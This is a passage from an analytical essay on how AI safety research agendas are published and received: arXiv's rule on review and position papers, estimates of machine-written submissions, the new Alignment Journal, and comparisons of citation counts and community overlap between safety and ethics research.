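arXiv maintains that the policy itself is not new. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, review articles and position papers were never on arXiv's list of accepted types, and ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology. Other subject categories may adopt the same practice if they see a similar rise in machine-written papers. For authors, though, the change is real. *Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems* and the RLHF agenda all appeared on arXiv before any journal or conference had accepted them.

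### The three agendas under the present rule

arXiv has no category for agenda papers, so a moderator would have to decide whether each one was a review, a position paper or ordinary research. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, report what a contact inside arXiv told them about the procedure. An automatic filter first sorts papers by title and abstract alone, and a human moderator makes the final decision on those it flags.

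The RLHF agenda would be the easiest to classify. Casper and colleagues write in their abstract that they "survey" open problems and "overview" techniques, and Elazar and Antoniak used both words as signs of a review paper when collecting examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would also be easy to classify, because its authors labelled it a position paper when they posted it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is harder to classify. Its abstract mentions a review of earlier work, a list of practical problems and suggested research directions. Different moderators might call it a review, call it a position paper, or let it through as research. Its proposed experiments would support treating it as research, but the title and abstract don't mention them.

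| Agenda | Posted on arXiv | Probable class | Wait for qualifying review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | June 2016 | Uncertain | No known end, since no reviewed version seems to exist |
| *Unsolved Problems* | September 2021 | Position paper | No known end, for the same reason |
| RLHF agenda | July 2023 | Review article | About five months |

These waits assume that the authors would have acted as they did, but the present rule would have given them a reason to seek review. TMLR, the journal that accepted the RLHF agenda, opened only in March 2022. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had submitted *Unsolved Problems* when the journal opened and waited 113 days, its median for long papers in 2024, they would have had a decision around July 2022. That is nine or ten months after they posted the paper. ICML's position paper track, the other obvious route, began with the 2024 meeting.

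*Concrete Problems* had neither option in 2016, and waiting for TMLR would have taken six years. The paper would probably have appeared elsewhere sooner. *AI Magazine* had published a list of research priorities the year before, and Google and OpenAI could have posted the paper on their own websites the day they announced it. The rule might therefore have kept *Concrete Problems* off arXiv without greatly reducing its early readership.

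The rule delays a paper longer if a conference rejects it first. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann called their paper on the alignment problem a position paper, and ICML rejected it in 2023. Under the 2025 rule, they would probably have had to keep it off arXiv until ICLR accepted it for 2024, and readers would have had only the earlier forum report in the meantime.

The rule might not apply to some agendas. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has no experiments and apparently no peer-reviewed version, but it introduces new concepts and does not present itself as a survey. A moderator could reasonably class it as research and post it at once. Authors now have a reason to write abstracts that present their agendas as research. Those who submit to ICML's position track cannot easily do this, because ICML requires the word "Position" in the title.

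The rule covers only computer science, so authors might try to avoid it by listing an agenda under statistics. But moderators hold back papers that seem to be in the wrong category, and they would likely hold back an agenda about language models.

### How much machine-written text the rule catches

arXiv gave no figures to support its claim about machine-written surveys, so Elazar and Antoniak produced some. They labelled 200 computer science papers by hand as review or non-review, counting position papers as reviews, and used them to choose and test a language model that sorts papers by title and abstract. They then applied this classifier to large samples of arXiv papers and estimated how many abstracts a machine had written. One of their two methods was Pangram, a commercial detector, which raised no false alarms on papers from before ChatGPT.

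Machine-written text was more common in reviews. Pangram flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews from 2025, up from 7.4% in 2023. For other papers, the share rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. But Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv posted only 12,000 computer science reviews in 2025, compared with 141,000 other papers in the field. They estimate that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers were machine-written, or almost six other papers for every review. Multiplying their rates by their totals gives somewhat higher numbers, about 5,200 and 32,900, but a similar ratio.

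Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. This assumes that every paper takes about the same effort to check. Dietterich complained that surveys are hard to judge, since a moderator has to know a literature well to see whether a summary adds anything to it. If a doubtful survey takes six times as long to check as a doubtful experimental paper, the two groups take up equal amounts of moderators' time. Nobody has published such timings. Elazar and Antoniak also consider whether arXiv is targeting the kind of paper that is easiest to generate. They doubt that this reason will hold for long, because AI systems are getting better at producing ordinary research papers too.

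The detector's results for abstracts also may not hold for full papers. When Elazar and Antoniak gave Pangram the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. Many authors had apparently used AI for the abstract but written most of the paper themselves.

The study's most important finding for AI safety is that the share of reviews varies widely between fields. The classifier labelled 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category as reviews, compared with 15.8% in Artificial Intelligence, 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak also sorted the papers by topic, using labels from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research. "Safety Research" had the highest share of reviews of any topic, at 59.7%. This label is not the same as AI safety, and in a check of 20 papers, two had the wrong topic. Some of the reviews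 will also have passed peer review, so the rule would not have excluded all of them. Still, the rule affects a field that often writes about what it should do next more than one that mainly reports scores on image benchmarks.

### Delay, status and other outlets

The rule's most obvious drawback is delay. People could read the RLHF agenda as a preprint while TMLR reviewed it. If moderators class a new agenda as a review or position paper, readers will have to wait for peer review unless the authors publish it elsewhere. A delay of four or five months may matter little for problems that will stay open for years, but it matters more when an agenda is about a method already in use at companies, as RLHF was in 2023.

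The delay does not necessarily improve the paper much either. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that several studies had found most papers change little in peer review, though he added that a small change, such as inserting the word "no", can have a large effect. The two abstracts of the RLHF agenda differ by one word. Sigurðsson also said that many breakthrough papers had been "concept papers with flaws", which other people later cleaned up. He was talking about theoretical work in general, not the 2025 rule, but his remark supports letting readers see such papers early.

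A commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* also observed that in computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself be a "status-conferring accomplishment". Losing that status probably affects young researchers most. Usman Anwar was a second-year doctoral student when he led the 2024 agenda on language models. A student in his position would now have to wait for a journal's decision before the work appeared on arXiv, perhaps while applying for jobs.

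The old practice may not have been kinder to newcomers. 404 Media reported that arXiv had accepted review articles when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher, so an unknown student was unlikely to benefit. Anyone can, in principle, provide proof of acceptance, and TMLR accepts more than half of the papers it receives. The stronger complaint is that, before acceptance, a company can publish an agenda on its own website and announce it to a large audience, but a student without an employer or a well-known co-author has no comparable outlet.

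The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that supporters of open science have started to "build journals by accident" by adding filters whenever AI makes them nervous. In her view, arXiv has let its volunteers' available time determine how much research enters the record, though she accepts that they are under severe pressure. Her alternative would face the same shortage of people, and Dietterich replies that arXiv does not have the people.

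### Further limits in 2026

arXiv does not seem to have published how many papers it has rejected under the rule, or how often authors have appealed. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions and did not get it, so they could study only papers that arXiv had posted. Without those data, outsiders cannot tell how moderators treat borderline cases such as agendas, or whether well-known authors still find it easier to get through.

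The rule has not solved the problem of volume. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016, three months after *Concrete Problems* appeared. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. This growth is unsurprising if Elazar and Antoniak are right that reviews made up only about 8% of computer science papers in 2025.

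arXiv has since added restrictions that apply to every kind of paper. In May 2026 it announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit AI output without checking it, for example with references to papers that do not exist. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a section chair has to confirm the evidence and that authors can appeal. After the suspension, everything these authors submit must first have been accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference. In computer science, people who write agendas may now have to meet the same condition without having done anything wrong.

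On 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited how much each person can submit. According to Avasthi, the limit is two papers a month and three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count toward it. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Authors who submit an agenda hoping that a moderator will treat it as research therefore lose half of their monthly allowance if the moderator doesn't.

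### Where else an agenda can appear

Authors who do not want to wait can publish an agenda elsewhere first, such as in a university repository. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's notice by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their review and position papers. Each deposited paper immediately gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite. At least one author must be at Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt was there when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so he could have deposited it under today's arrangements.

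An institute can also publish an agenda in its own report, as MIRI did in 2014 and 2016, and researchers can post one on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum without formal review. These routes are fast, but they mostly reach people who already care about AI safety, which may have limited the uptake of MIRI's agendas. It is unclear which of these routes authors have used most since the rule took effect.

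An author can also go through peer review first, at TMLR or in a position paper track, and post the paper on arXiv after acceptance.

### A journal for alignment research

AI safety researchers have also started their own journal. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that the journal was open for submissions, having previously taken papers only by invitation. Donors fund it, and its main funder for the first year is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors.

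The editors and advisers include several people who worked on the earlier agendas or the research that followed them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the RLHF agenda, is one of eight senior editors. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the gridworlds. The reviewers may therefore be more familiar with this kind of work than those at a large conference. The critics who find AI safety too insular could object that the field is now also certifying its own papers. Some of the other editors come from neighbouring fields, which partly answers that objection. One is a neuroscientist who studies the theory of deep learning.

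The Alignment Journal's review process differs from a conference's. The journal pays its reviewers and gives them a bonus for finishing early. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of each paper, and the editors use language models to help with the workflow. Papers under review appear on the journal's website, where researchers can volunteer to review them. Every published paper comes with a summary of its review, which gives readers more information than acceptance alone. This would be useful for agendas, since their claims vary so much in how well the evidence supports them.

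The journal's standards are almost the opposite of the demand for experiments in machine learning. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* (2026) asks for a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim can be a theorem or a conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong". The editors reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of AI systems' abilities that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance.

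Agenda papers are still not easy to publish there. The editors also reject, without review, agendas and position essays "lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution", and surveys that do little to synthesise their material. An accepted paper must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, whereas TMLR requires only that some of its readers would be interested.

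Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda might do well by these standards, because its argument about decisions between identical programs does not depend on any existing system. The RLHF agenda is harder to judge. Its example of the evaluator who prefers A to B is a precise argument about what can be learned from comparisons, but many of its other problems are specific to one training method. Its last part is about company disclosure, and the journal is currently unlikely to review work on governance. *Unsolved Problems* might be rejected before review, because its motivations are short and its directions are broad.

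The journal requires every submission to be public already on arXiv or another standard repository. Because arXiv will not post some agendas before peer review, the editors make an exception for types of paper that the appropriate repository does not allow. An author could submit such an agenda to the journal, get it accepted and then send arXiv the acceptance as proof of review. arXiv's moderators would decide whether to recognise a journal that has only just opened.

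## What the citation counts show across the cases

Universities and funders often treat a paper's citation count, the number of later works that cite it, as a measure of influence. Agenda papers are meant to get other people working on something, and citation counts measure this imperfectly because researchers can cite an agenda without working on any of its problems, or work on one of them without citing the agenda.

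The agendas also reached their readers by different routes, which could have raised or lowered their counts.

| Agenda | Year | Route | Peer review | Form of its proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | 2014 | MIRI report, then a book | None known on release | Mathematical questions |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | arXiv | None known | Experiments for all five problems |
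| Taylor and colleagues | 2016 | MIRI report, then a book | None known on release | Mostly theory, with one set of games to build |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | arXiv | None known | Conceptual questions |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | arXiv | None known | An assessment of 29 research directions |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 2021 | arXiv | None known | Broad directions for twelve problems |
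| Casper and colleagues | 2023 | arXiv, then TMLR | Journal | Techniques to develop |
| Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | arXiv, then TMLR | Journal | More than 200 research questions |

The dblp bibliography lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* only as preprints, which supports the "none known" entries for those two papers.

### One rough total and a better ranking

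No published source seems to give citation totals for all eight papers from the same database on the same date. For *Concrete Problems*, a commenter on a web forum gave a Google Scholar figure of about 5,000. This is a weak source because the commenter rounded the number, did not say when the count was made, and mentioned it in passing while discussing someone else's dataset. The figure is good enough for an order of magnitude, and works out to roughly 500 citations a year.

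*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) documents its method and ranks *Concrete Problems* by citations, but does not give a citation total. It uses a map of science, built at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that groups publications into clusters according to who cites whom. *Concrete Problems* was the second most cited of the 1,268 works in a cluster on the risks and future of AI. Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* came first by a wide margin. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* came next, although Moravec's book came out 28 years before *Concrete Problems*.

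Citation totals from different databases are hard to compare because each database covers different documents. Google Scholar counts citations from student theses, reports and other documents that a database of journals and conferences leaves out. The Georgetown map combines six sources, including arXiv and a large Chinese collection.

Citation counts are also harder to compare when a paper has two versions. Suppose 300 works cite the preprint of the RLHF agenda and 200 others cite the journal version. A database that combines the versions will show 500 citations, while one that separates them will show 300 and 200. OpenAlex, the open research catalogue, keeps the copies of a work in one record. Someone who compared one agenda's total from OpenAlex with another's from Google Scholar could mistake a difference in how versions are counted for a difference in influence.

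### Agendas and experiments compared

Figures for experimental papers are slightly better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which examines the philosophical assumptions of influential alignment research, starts from four papers that its researchers considered canonical. All four report experiments, and each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar. One is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. Two are from the AI company Anthropic. Askell and colleagues tested simple ways of aligning a general language assistant in 2021, and Bai and colleagues trained a helpful and harmless assistant with RLHF in 2022. The fourth is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

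Three of these papers can each be paired with one of the three main agendas. The RLHF agenda has the loosest match, since its partner came out 15 months earlier. Each partner's count of "more than 1,000" gives a minimum citation rate, which we can use to calculate how many citations the matching agenda would have needed by August 2026 to keep up with that minimum.

| Agenda | Experimental partner | Partner's minimum rate | Total the agenda needs to match it |
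|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | 110 a year | 1,100 |
| *Unsolved Problems*, September 2021 | Askell and colleagues, December 2021 | 210 a year | 1,000 |
| RLHF agenda, July 2023 | Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | 230 a year | 700 |

In the first row, the preferences paper had been public for about 9.2 years, so 1,000 citations come to about 110 a year. At that rate, *Concrete Problems* would have about 1,100 citations after about 10.2 years. If the forum figure is even roughly right, *Concrete Problems* has more than four times that many.

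This does not show that the agenda is cited at a higher rate than the experiment. At 5,000 citations, *Concrete Problems* would have averaged 490 a year. The preferences paper would need only about 4,500 in total to equal that, and a paper with "more than 1,000" citations may well have that many. For the other two agendas, the table gives a threshold to check against a current count, but it does not show which paper is cited at a higher rate.

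In 2022, Toner and Acharya reported more than 6,000 citations for *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), a paper on images altered to fool a classifier. That is over 800 a year, compared with about 490 for *Concrete Problems*. The two figures come from different dates and probably different databases. Google Scholar usually finds more citations than other databases, so the real gap may be wider.

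All of these experimental papers are exceptional, however. The 2026 study chose its four partly for their high citation counts, and the paper on adversarial examples was one of the two most cited in an area with thousands of papers. A fairer test would compare typical counts for all safety papers from 2016 with experiments and all those without. The figures above support only the conclusion that one agenda without experiments gained a readership of the same order as some of the field's best-known experimental work.

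The 2026 study also included no agenda among its canonical papers. The study is about human values in AI, and its four canonical papers deal with assistants or agents trained to do what people prefer, so a general list of safety problems was unlikely to be chosen. The omission therefore doesn't necessarily show that researchers see experiments as what defined the field.

### Authors, publicity and timing

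Well-known authors attract readers whatever they write. Comparing *Concrete Problems* with the preferences paper controls for this better than the other two pairings do, because Amodei and Christiano worked on both. But the two papers differ in publication status. Christiano's publication list places the preferences paper at the NIPS 2017 conference (now NeurIPS) and gives only a year for *Concrete Problems*. Some researchers prefer to cite reviewed work, so *Concrete Problems* may have lost citations by remaining a preprint.

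Authors' employers probably affect citation counts as well. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, looks at the most cited tenth of AI safety articles from each year. Google produced the most of these, followed by Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are among the biggest producers of AI safety articles overall. *Concrete Problems* had authors at both Google and Stanford. Google's lead could reflect its name, its computers or the quality of its research, and the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

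No one can say how many citations *Concrete Problems* received because OpenAI and Olah, on behalf of Google, announced it. An ideal experiment would have a large laboratory and an unknown student post the same paper. The closest real comparison is with the MIRI agenda by Taylor and colleagues, but its content also differed from that of *Concrete Problems*.

Timing affects the yearly averages most directly. *AI safety* (2020), an early attempt to measure the field, found marked growth from 2015 on, and ETO estimates that the number of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. Few people could cite *Concrete Problems* in its first years because the field was still small. The RLHF agenda appeared when the field was large, eight months after the release of ChatGPT had made its subject famous. The same citation rate would therefore have been a greater achievement in 2017 than in 2023.

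Age also has the opposite effect, increasing the number of citations a paper receives each year. Once a paper becomes the standard reference for a problem, newcomers copy the citation from one another's introductions, and a growing field has more newcomers every year. *Concrete Problems* was early enough to benefit from this. Average citations per year hide both effects, which only separate counts for each year would show.

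### The advantage of surveys

Surveys tend to collect more citations than papers that report a single result, because one reference to a survey can cover a whole literature. Agenda papers are similar enough to surveys to benefit in the same way. For example, an author who writes that RLHF has many known flaws can cite Casper and colleagues instead of a separate paper for each flaw.

Toner and Acharya's map has three clusters on reward learning, which covers ways for a machine to learn what people want. The most cited work in these clusters is a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. It has more citations than two original papers from 2000 and 2004 that introduced important methods and had more time to be cited. But original research is the most cited in the two other areas Toner and Acharya studied, robustness and interpretability. In interpretability, a 2014 paper that introduced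 a new way to see what happens inside an image classifier has more than twice as many citations as the next most cited work.

OpenAlex partly corrects for differences between types of paper by reporting the percentile of each work's citation count among works of the same type, year and subfield. Suppose an agenda has 300 citations, a typical experimental paper of the same year has 80 and a typical survey has 250. The agenda has almost four times as many citations as the experimental paper but only 20% more than the survey, so how successful it looks depends on which type it is compared with.

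The result then depends on how the agenda is classified, and even people who know these papers well disagree about that. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*, calls them "position papers on research agendas" in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The institute's survey of research topics calls *Concrete Problems* a "review". An agenda needs a much higher citation count to stand out if the database classifies it as a review than if it classifies it as an ordinary article. The adjustment also does not account for differences in authorship, publicity or the quality of the ideas.

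### What a citation can mean

A citation count gives every citing paper the same weight, whether the paper lists an agenda among ten references to show that a topic exists, borrows the agenda's definition of reward hacking, or reports a year's work on an experiment the agenda proposed. Only the last is the kind of uptake that agenda writers hope for, though a shared definition can also be valuable to a young field.

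Researchers in computational linguistics have tried to measure the difference. One team had people rate how strongly individual references had influenced the papers that cited them, then trained a program to predict the ratings from the text. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.90. The papers came from computational linguistics, so the program might do less well on AI safety, where authors often discuss ideas instead of reusing software or data.

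Six works that cite *Concrete Problems* use it in a range of ways. They are a convenience sample, chosen because they discuss the agenda or its field directly, and are classified by what each takes from the agenda. A Future of Life Institute survey of topics "borrows heavily" from it and from both MIRI agendas. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, studies the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

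| Citing work | What it takes from *Concrete Problems* | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues' gridworlds | The side-effects problem, an example and several possible penalties | Turns a proposal into a test |
| Christiano and colleagues | The worry about wrong objectives, and a comparison for odd behaviour in Pong | Background |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | Definitions of problems, as one of eight named sources | Definition |
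| Future of Life Institute | Topics for a longer list | Basis for another survey |
| Raji and Dobbe | The choice of problems | Criticism |
| Roytburg and Miller | A step in the field's history, from philosophy to technical research | Background |

Each of the six citing papers adds one to the agenda's citation count, including Raji and Dobbe's, which is entirely about the agenda. Only the gridworlds paper clearly turns one of the agenda's proposals into a test. The preferences paper comes close to carrying out another, but a reader could not tell this from its citations alone.

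The sample cannot show how common each use is. Jan Leike co-wrote three of the six works. All six deal with AI safety or ethics, so the sample includes no mainstream machine learning paper that mentions the agenda in its first paragraph. Such papers could easily make up most of the citation count.

A random sample could be used to estimate, with little work, how many citing papers use an agenda's proposals. Two people could independently classify the citing sentences in 100 papers drawn from the full list. If 10 of the 100 used a proposal from the agenda, the true share would probably lie between 4% and 16%, or between 200 and 800 papers out of 5,000. Even 200 would be impressive for a list of problems, and it would be a far better measure of uptake than the total citation count. Nobody seems to have published such a sample for any of the agendas.

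Citation counts also exclude influence that doesn't lead to a citation. The NSF's call for proposals closely resembles *Unsolved Problems*, and the resulting programme funded researchers who may never have read it. Students who learn about a problem from a course or a textbook will probably cite something newer.

### Readers outside AI safety

Field-wide data can help show whether safety research reaches people outside the field. ETO estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. The average safety article has 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

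At first sight, the citation counts suggest a wide readership. If all the citations came from the 30,000 articles, each article would have had to cite 33 others in the set, which would fill most or all of many reference lists. Some citations must come from safety articles published after 2022, but the counts are still hard to explain without many readers outside AI safety.

The problem is that ETO defines safety broadly. It counts any article whose main subject is directly related to making AI systems do their job with minimal side effects in real conditions. The prominent clusters include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Many people who study these subjects would not describe themselves as AI safety researchers and have no particular interest in the agendas. Toner and Acharya used a narrower definition, covering eight clusters with some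 15,000 papers, and found that safety made up less than 1% of AI research.

Averages also hide how unevenly citations are spread. If one article in a hundred has 2,000 citations and the other 99 have 13 each, the average is about 33. ETO gives no median, so the typical safety article may be cited no more than the typical AI article. The comparison is even less informative about agenda papers, which are a tiny part of the 30,000 articles.

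Toner and Acharya grouped papers by their citation links, and their map placed *Concrete Problems* with work by Kurzweil and Bostrom in a cluster that includes philosophy, futurism and studies of public opinion. They judged only 41% of the cluster relevant to AI safety. The technical clusters on robustness and reward learning were separate. As of 2021, then, an agenda written to move the discussion from philosophy to machine learning was still closely tied to the general discussion of AI risk. Because the map assigns each paper to a cluster by its strongest links, the agenda could still have had many citations from the technical clusters. But its placement is a reason not to read its high citation total as a count of machine learning researchers working on its problems.

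The number of researchers who could take up a problem also depends on where they work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 438 of the 3,140 university papers (14%) and 255 of the 1,272 company papers (20%). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and published little on policy or on risks after a system's release. Casper and colleagues' sections on reward models therefore had a large potential audience in industry, but their proposals on what companies should disclose had a much smaller one.

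Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of citations, partly because citations are a noisy measure of how readers received a work. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They classified authors whose papers matched only safety keywords as safety researchers, those whose papers matched only ethics keywords as ethics researchers, and the rest as mixed. They mainly found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two communities.

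The 83.1% figure almost certainly leaves out mixed authors, who had used terms from both safety and ethics and make up 51% of the 4,564 regular authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two, so 4.9 out of every 5.9 stay inside a community. That gives 83.1% without counting any mixed authors. Such a large mixed group is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety and ethics are closed off from each other.

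The study's other results are more modest but more convincing. A safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random, so the separation is real but not dramatic. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. That figure is still 52.9% under shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors and little from the divide.

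The study excludes preprints and journals, so it covers none of the three main agendas and offers only indirect evidence about their readers. Someone who proposes a safety problem will find collaborators in the ethics community less often than chance would predict, but may still find readers there. Raji and Dobbe, for example, read *Concrete Problems* closely, which a co-author network would not show.

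Ahmed and colleagues studied the same question qualitatively, looking at how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They describe four channels: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a university group, read the forums, take a job at a technology company and keep reading the community's papers there. The FTX Future Fund paid for many of the organisations and projects involved until it collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

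Some agendas spread through these channels, including *Unsolved Problems* through its prize competitions. A citation that results from such a prize is genuine, but it is weaker evidence that the agenda persuaded anyone than a citation from a researcher unconnected to the funder.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out other research communities and do not trace the path of any single paper, so they cannot say what share of an agenda's readers came from outside the AI safety community. They describe members of that community working at technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so a researcher's employer is not enough to tell whether a citation comes from an insider. Measuring the share would require checking who funded and trained the people who cite an agenda, and what they used it for.
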